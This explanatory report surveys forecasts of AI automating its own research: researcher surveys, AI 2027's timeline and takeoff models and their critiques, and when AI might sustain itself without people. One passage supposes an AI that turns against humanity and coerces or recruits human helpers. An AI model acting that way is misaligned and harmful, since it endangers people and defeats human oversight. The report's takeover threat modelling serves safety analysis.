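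Raw materials are unlikely to be the first limit. A hundred million robots weighing 70 kilograms each would total 7 million tonnes, less than half a per cent of the steel the world makes in a year. Special materials, such as those in motor magnets, could run short much sooner. A new mine often takes more than ten years to open, and although AI can speed up the planning, digging still takes time.

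The same applies to energy. If each robot used 500 watts continuously, a hundred million would need 50 gigawatts, between 1% and 2% of the world's current electricity generation. Six more doublings would raise that to 3,200 gigawatts, nearly all of current generation, not counting factories or data centres. Growth could start on existing power supplies, but it couldn't continue for long unless new power stations kept pace.

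### When AI could sustain itself without people

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could maintain and expand its own population without any human mental or physical labour. If a plague killed everyone, such systems would keep their power stations running, repair their machines, mine quartz and make new chips. In the NASA study's terms, they would have reached full closure.

She thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, and his median estimate is 50 years. His scepticism comes partly from reporting on delivery robots. Six years ago he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus and expected them to spread everywhere. The robots worked, and the company has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not common.

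Cotra and Lee disagree less about growth than these numbers suggest. Cotra estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids have been made so far. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled output annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 17. Lee allows a similar 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. They mainly disagree about whether today's humanoids count as that prototype.

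Cotra suspects that existing robots mostly lack good enough software. If so, better AI could quickly make them useful, as ENPIRE did on a small scale by improving what the same arms could do. Lee thinks their bodies fall short too, especially in touch, energy use and durability. Some faults do need new hardware, as with Meta's colour-blind inventory robots, though a colour camera is much easier to supply than a humanlike hand. Cotra also considers a route without humanoids, in which very capable AI develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that AI could discover such technology so quickly.

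Partial self-sufficiency would come earlier. Cotra describes an AI population that knows how to do everything but still needs people for physical work, and directs them through cameras and earpieces they wear. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cost-effectively, although he hopes people would refuse.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the robots would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could operate with only thousands of people. Lee expects far more, because the jobs left for people are scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that needed a person for only 1% of the work would still need that person to be in Chile.

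Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. Taking 20 million as an example, and assuming that the AI population stays the same size:

| Share of the work automated | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 million |
| 99% | 200,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 |
| 99.995% | 1,000 |

Each step could save a lot of labour and still leave AI dependent on people. Cotra argues that how many people it depends on matters for safety, because an AI system that turned against humanity might coerce or recruit a few thousand helpers but would find it much harder to control millions.

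She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track over time how many people it needs. Lee would watch the cost and repairability of humanoids in particular. If factories fill up with specialised machines while humanoids remain rare, he would conclude that people will keep doing the last few per cent of the work.

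## Surveys: what researchers and forecasters expect

Cotra and Lee are both well informed, yet they differ by decades on when AI could sustain itself. Surveys and interviews show how common such views are and what reasons people give for them. Few of the researchers surveyed or interviewed rule out recursive self-improvement, but they are divided on whether it would cause an intelligence explosion. The dates they predict are much less reliable, because rewording a question can move the answer by decades and most respondents have expected slower progress than occurred.

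### Interviews with 25 researchers

The most detailed reasons come from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

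Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress gradually, first speeding up coding, then taking over parts of research projects, and finally running whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 doubted that growth would be explosive. These views are compatible because AI could help improve itself even if that feedback loop weakened over time.

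Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Eleven participants named compute as a possible limit and five named data. These counts include only participants who raised each subject in conversation, so more might have agreed if asked directly.

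Participants also described what would change their minds. One company researcher was watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, which seemed about five doublings away. This person assumed four months per doubling, which would put it in spring 2027. Public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks by November 2026, and at the current pace they would pass 40 hours around January 2027. A non-profit researcher wanted to see AI train a 7-billion-parameter model almost unaided. Amazon's agents have since post-trained a much larger model, but they did not pretrain it.

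### Company researchers and academics

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome.

Each group offered reasons for the disagreement. Company staff said they had watched models overcome one supposed limit after another, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improvement. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors. By contrast, one PhD student said, an academic who raises the subject risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies.

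Company researchers have access to unreleased models, which is a good reason to take them seriously, but they aren't neutral. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that much of the evidence about AI's role in research is self-reported by people with an incentive to emphasise it. It also points out that companies might need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace.

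The sample can't show how common these views are among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most declined or didn't reply. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. One person devised the categories, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

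### METR's forecasting pilot

METR (2025) collected numerical forecasts from eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The main question was whether progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by the same factor in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the later one.

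| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Median chance of each extreme social outcome | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The month-long projects brought the two groups close together. Hypothetical success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, made little difference because many forecasters already expected AI to master it by 2027. This suggests that a test settles disagreements best when people disagree about whether AI will pass it.

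The extreme outcomes included world energy use doubling or halving in a year, and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Experts and superforecasters still gave very different forecasts for these outcomes when METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters disagreed, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

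With eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so it can shift if one person changes their answer. On some questions, participants differed by several orders of magnitude. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but this doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because the estimate covered only one company and a smaller speed-up than the forecast did.

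### Why more evidence may not end the disagreement

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a private workshop in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind.

| Model | What AI automates | What happens to progress |
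|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share, eventually everything | It keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | A growing share | It levels off because each gain yields too little further progress |
| Amdahl's law | Some activities only | The remaining human work limits it |
| Expanding pie | Existing tasks, while new ones keep appearing for people | It may be very fast, with people still central |

All four models predict that AI will at first write more code and run more experiments, so supporters of each can see the same early data as confirmation. They can also explain away results that don't fit. In 2025, AI systems were poor at using a mouse and keyboard, which a sceptic could take as a sign of limited intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the AI to the computer and predict rapid improvement once somebody fixed it.

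Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. That is probably too pessimistic about the more specific versions of these models. Under the expanding-pie model, for example, researchers will keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, which a company could check by listing its researchers' tasks every few months.

Participants did agree that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. They also wanted companies to disclose more, including how spending is divided between staff and AI agents, how large the tasks delegated to agents are, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some figures on delegation, but they still choose what to release.

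Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the AI companies. Some thought that AI able to automate AI research would be good at almost everything. Others expected it to need new data and slow trial and error in each field, which would give governments time to respond.

### Large surveys since 2016

The longest series of surveys covers researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, in which 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied. The survey asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

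| Survey | People | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the figures up to 2023, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives those for 2024. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for every task hardly changed, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that also gave 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. The largest change came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

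Grace and colleagues also asked participants about the argument that a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median participant gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. But for the two years after machines could do every task, the median participant gave only a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress and a 10% chance of AI vastly better than people at every profession. Over 30 years, those figures rose to 80% and 60%. The typical respondent therefore took the argument seriously but expected the effects to come more slowly than they would in an explosion.

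### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In 2023, the survey's date for when every task would be automatable was 24 years away, but its date for every occupation was 93 years away. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task of a surgeon better and more cheaply than a person, they can do the surgeon's whole job.

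Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. People may think of a "task" as short and well defined, and of an "occupation" as including responsibility and dealing with others. Before giving a date for all occupations, participants also considered four particular jobs and then thought of one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them picture the hardest cases. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

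The estimates also depended on the form of the question. Some participants named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. That difference is larger than the 13-year change in the overall date between 2022 and 2023.

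Trends are more trustworthy than the dates, because later rounds repeated the same questions and any bias in the wording should be similar each time. Both dates have become earlier since 2022. Asking about shares of work also avoids part of the problem. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three conferences. The median forecast was 25 years until AI had a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and 50 years for 99%.

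### Who answers

Every forecast in that survey differed by the conference respondents attended. Respondents at a meeting on human-level AI expected it sooner, and were more certain, than those at general AI conferences.

Volunteers can differ even more. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 among people who chose to enter its previous forecasting survey. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior, with fairly short timelines and a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Wording again explains part of the difference from the conference surveys, because this survey asked only about cognitive tasks. Although the volunteers were unrepresentative, their forecasts of AI's benchmark scores for 2025 were about right.

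Only about 10% of those invited replied to the 2024 conference survey. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, who have seen the newest models but now publish less at these conferences.

A poll from October 2026 is more recent but has a small sample. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that, of 103 AI researchers, 26% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% thought it would never happen. If researchers who thought it already existed were twice as likely as others to respond, their true share would be about 15%. The definition required only "reduced" human involvement, so researchers who agreed about what AI does today could still disagree about whether it counts as recursive self-improvement.

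### When they answer

Forecasts can go out of date before anyone publishes them. The 2024 conference survey appeared in September 2026, but its participants answered before Anthropic released Claude Code.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test. The panel has since raised its expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

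This was part of a wider pattern. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These errors don't prove that current forecasts also underestimate progress, since people have had time to adjust. But they do show why surveys can't replace measurements. The median date can move five years earlier because respondents changed their minds, even if AI has been progressing at the same rate all along.

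### The case for co-improvement

Researchers also disagree about what should happen. In the 2024 conference survey, 34% wanted AI development to go faster, 34% wanted it to go slower and 29% favoured the current pace. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, argue for changing the goal of AI development rather than its pace. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than AI that replaces them.

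They argue that this would be faster because people and AI are good at different things and AI isn't yet ready to improve itself alone. Major advances such as the transformer took people years of effort and many dead ends, so a better research partner could shorten the search for the next one. Working together would also be safer, because people could steer the work at every step and AI could help them find flaws in its own design.

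Developers would have to train AI directly to collaborate with people on research. Weston and Foerster observe that AI became good at coding after companies put great effort into coding, and they expect the same for collaboration. They propose tests and training data for each stage of joint research, from choosing a problem to analysing errors. They would judge success by whether the research improves, not by the number of papers. They expect the process to end in superintelligence that could improve itself, with people also becoming more capable along the way.

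The claim about safety is easier to defend than the claim about speed. Requiring a person to understand and approve each step slows the work, and the delay matters more as AI gets faster. One professor told Field and colleagues that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". Anthropic's agents have outperformed two researchers on a problem with a clear score, although the agents used far more working hours.

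Collaboration looks more promising where nobody can score the result automatically. OpenAI's researchers reported that some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra came out of conversations with its coding agent. But Weston and Foerster present no experiment comparing teams of people and AI agents with AI agents working alone. A fair test would give both the same open-ended research problems and the same compute, then have independent researchers judge the results without knowing who produced them. If the agents did as well alone, companies would have little commercial reason to keep people involved, and co-improvement would depend on rules or on agreements between companies.

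## Forecasts that depend on the feedback loop

Unlike a survey answer, a forecasting model shows which assumptions produce its date. The best-known model comes from the group that published the 2025 scenario AI 2027. Its members now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Other forecasts give dates up to 2040 and beyond. Some concern different milestones, and some assume that progress will need more chips, robots or factories as well as better software.

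### How to build such a forecast

A forecaster first extends the trend in a measure of capability until it reaches a milestone, such as an AI that can do all of a company's coding. The forecaster then assumes how much faster research becomes at that milestone and calculates how soon the faster research will reach the next one.

For example, suppose the best models have a time horizon of one working day, and an automated coder needs a horizon of one month, or 20 working days. A 20-fold increase takes 4.3 doublings. At METR's current rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that is 15.6 months, so a forecaster starting in December 2026 would expect the automated coder in about March 2028. The date moves a long way if either assumption is wrong:

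| Horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| Ten months | March 2029 | May 2031 |

The doubling time from 2019 to early 2025 was seven months. Starting from METR's longest measured horizon, 27 hours (more than three working days), would move the dates in the first column six months earlier. But 27 hours is the horizon at 50% success, and a company would probably want a more reliable coder.

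Now suppose people without AI would need four years to get from the automated coder to an AI as good as the best human researchers. AI makes research 5 times as fast at the start of that stretch and 25 times as fast at the end. If the speed-up grows by a constant percentage for each unit of progress,

calendar time = H · (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

where H is the time people would need alone, and m₁ and m₂ are the first and last speed-ups. The four years shrink to about five months, which puts the automated researcher in August 2028. With speed-ups of 2 and 4 instead, the same stretch would take 17 months.

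### The story and the numbers in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The story tracks a "progress multiplier", which compares the pace of algorithmic progress with and without AI's help. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, meaning that it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier leaves out growth in compute. According to the text reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, algorithms supply about half of all AI progress, so a multiplier of 3 would make overall progress about twice as fast.

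*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose use of AI makes its algorithmic progress three times as fast by January 2027. In March it runs 200,000 copies of a "superhuman coder", which do as much work as 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because OpenBrain has to choose experiments and wait for their results.

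*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the estimates behind the rest of the story. It uses a rounder multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder. The last column below applies the formula above to its median estimates.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Calendar time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | 4.8 months |
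| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 1.9 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | | |

AI would do in about ten months what would take people 118 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gives a median of about a year. Its 80% range for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

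The predicted speed depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. If it stayed at 5, the 118 years of work would take almost 24 years. The evidence for the higher multipliers is weak, and the figure of 25 relies mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The estimate of 95 years has an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

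With a high multiplier, research can also soon run out of things to discover. If ordinary research would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, research going 100 times as fast would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

### The dispute over the timeline model

The story's starting date, March 2027 for the superhuman coder, came from a separate model. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Each gave a probability of at least 40% that every doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

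That curve makes the required horizon surprisingly unimportant. Leaving out adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research, the times from March 2025 are:

| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |

On the faster curve, a requirement 80 times as demanding adds less than eight months. The doubling times add up to 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), when the horizon becomes infinite.

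The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) that this curve would still produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon were a trillion years. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

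An infinite horizon could describe an AI that can complete a task of any length, so it isn't absurd in itself. titotal's stronger point is that the 10% figure largely determines the predicted date, yet the original model used a fixed value with little evidence for it. One argument for the figure was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training. But shorter delays would make recent progress look faster than it was, so this weakened the case for the figure, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

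AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* thanked titotal for finding mistakes but denied that they made the model bad. Lifland's May 2025 update had moved this method's median from 2027 to 2029.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. Over the next 20 months, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months would have raised that to about 21 hours, and the accelerating curve would have raised it to about 47 hours. METR later measured a horizon of 27 hours, which is closer to the constant-doubling projection, but it had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

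Lifland and Jurkovic's second method started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks. It then added the months AI would need to learn to handle large codebases, vague instructions and other difficulties of real work. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps totaled about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The model shortened that total to account for AI's growing help.

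An error in the code exaggerated that help. For example, when the multiplier started at 1.1 and ended at 8.5, the program used 3.06 as the halfway value instead of 1.87. Correcting the error moved the median date by about nine months. Errors of this size are one reason to trust a forecaster's overall judgement more than the model's output. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was already 2030, later than the median from either model.

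### How the forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project first moved its forecasts later, then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

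| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |

An automated coder is a slightly weaker milestone than a superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

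*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) replaces the time horizon with coding uplift as its main measure. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra output from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the extra output doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 was required. At that rate, the extra output grows from 1 to 19 in 21 months, meeting the requirement in May 2028.

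This method is less sensitive to the requirement. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But the method is very sensitive to current uplift, which staff tend to overestimate. If uplift in August was actually 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the automated coder would arrive almost two years later, in 2030. Kokotajlo drew some confidence from the fact that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. But their agreement is weak support because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

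### Predictions compared with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%, and the August update gives 70–90%.

OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The scenario also predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. For mid-2026, it predicted that China would have merged its AI projects into one national effort, which had not visibly happened, and it assumed that the leading American companies would be more secure than they were.

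An average over such different measures can hide the one that matters most for the feedback loop. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The critic argued that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but it is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

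METR's audit supplied better evidence on that question and supported the opposite conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They put this five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

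The size of the lead depends on how one converts METR's figure. If algorithms supply half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a multiplier of 2.4. The scenario reaches that around January 2027, which makes the lead about three months. Ord reads the benchmark scores as showing a speed-up of 1.4, which would remove the lead. If AI caused 80% of that smaller speed-up, the multiplier would be about 1.6, little more than OpenBrain had in early 2026.

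### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They now define that arrival as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
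| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

For the last method, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and discarded every run that didn't match METR's finding. The remaining runs come from a part of the model that they had considered very unlikely. These runs may show what happens in a world like the present one, or the model may be wrong about how the speed-up arises. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

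The simpler methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. Much of their evidence also comes from one source, Anthropic, which supplied the staff estimates, the automation levels and the records behind METR's audit. A mistake in how Anthropic measures AI's contribution could therefore affect several rows of the table.

All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

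### Forecasts by companies and other researchers

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. Its definition of an intern sets no minimum success rate. In October its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, a rate few managers would consider dependable. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) describes the system as a way for researchers to assign many bounded tasks at once.

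OpenAI has kept its March 2028 target for the automated researcher. The planned system would work under human supervision, which is less than the full replacement that Lifland and colleagues forecast for 2027. Meeting the target depends on agents getting better at planning research, the work they do least of now.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, the year he previously favoured. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) attributes the change to AI's seemingly creative results in mathematics and to TasteVal, a test of research judgement from P-Zero Research. The test has eight tasks from real AI development, with a baseline set by 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt, and scores have doubled roughly every three months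 since December 2025.

TasteVal measures how well AI designs experiments and interprets results, but not how well it chooses problems. Clark's date therefore assumes either that skill at those tasks will carry over to choosing problems, or that people can keep choosing them without slowing AI down much. In the second case, progress could be very fast, but it wouldn't be full self-improvement.

METR's report also led two researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to revise their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to thezvi. 80,000 Hours reports that Greenblatt admits having been seriously wrong and, because of the report, now considers superintelligence in the next year or two much more likely. Buck Shlegeris puts the chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year at about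 one in three. Both revisions depend on METR having read the redacted evidence correctly and on the speed-up continuing.

Greenblatt had already found another error. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be four times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, however, the horizon was only a half to a third as long as on METR's. Forecasters will get very different dates depending on which horizon they extrapolate, which is also the lesson of Naam's criticism.

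Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's record of automation and found that Claude could lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The record covers only a few months, and humans were still involved in all of the work in August, so the trend can't establish when their supervision will become unnecessary.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects progress to take longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. He has argued for some time that research needs growing compute for experiments, so adding AI researchers can't speed it up much. His argument matches the case in the growth model where labour is a poor substitute for compute. Another year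 of fast progress could fit both Greenblatt's and Erdil's dates, because companies are still adding chips.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Early forecasters were mostly too optimistic. In 1965, Good thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

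*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several later predictions. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 report, which compared the compute for training AI with estimates for the human brain, gave a median of 2050.

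Moravec's two dates are 30 years apart, although both relied on the growth of computing power. A single successful date is therefore weak evidence for the method behind it. People also remember Kurzweil and Legg partly because their predictions still look plausible, and have forgotten many forecasters whose dates failed.

Detailed predictions are a better test because they can fail in more ways. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted AI's progress year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said in 2025 that a reader who missed the date could have taken it for a somewhat garbled history of the preceding four years. That is an impressive record for near-term trends, but it doesn't test the steps in AI 2027 where AI research goes hundreds of times as fast.

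Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt defined "powerful AI" more precisely and gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Which forecasts need hardware

Research could be automated using chips that already exist or are on order, but a forecast of AI that no longer needs people must also allow time to build robots and factories.

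| Forecast | Date | What must improve |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | Software, while chip supply grows as planned |
| Full self-improvement becomes possible (Clark) | 2027 | Software |
| Supervised automated researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | Software, while chip supply grows as planned |
| Full automation (Erdil) | 2040 | Software and much more compute |
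| AI that sustains itself without people (Cotra) | Probably within 10 years | Software, chips, robots and factories |
| The same (Lee) | About 50 years away | Software, chips, robots and factories |

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains how hardware can turn a sudden takeoff into a gradual one. If AI needs more compute to get smarter, and more factories to get more compute, each round of improvement must wait for construction, and the process takes decades. In AI 2027, AI avoids the wait for more compute by using its existing compute more efficiently. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast assumes that training compute does not increase after the superhuman coder is developed.

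Spending and chip improvements together have raised the hardware supply about 3.75-fold a year. At that rate, if getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence required ten times as much hardware, the wait would be 21 months rather than the ten months AI 2027 forecasts. A hundredfold increase would take three and a half years. If progress also needed a new chip design, the company would have to wait about a year after finishing the design before it could use the chips.

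These delays are short compared with the decade or more that factories would need to make a hundred million robots. AI could therefore outperform every human researcher while still depending on millions of people for mining, construction and repairs.

Hardware can also make a takeoff faster. The AI Futures Project's August model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design and production. Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely, and Lifland shortens his own takeoff estimate for the same reason. On the software side, the August model did add a delay for the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm can help. This reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff.

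### Calls to slow down in 2026

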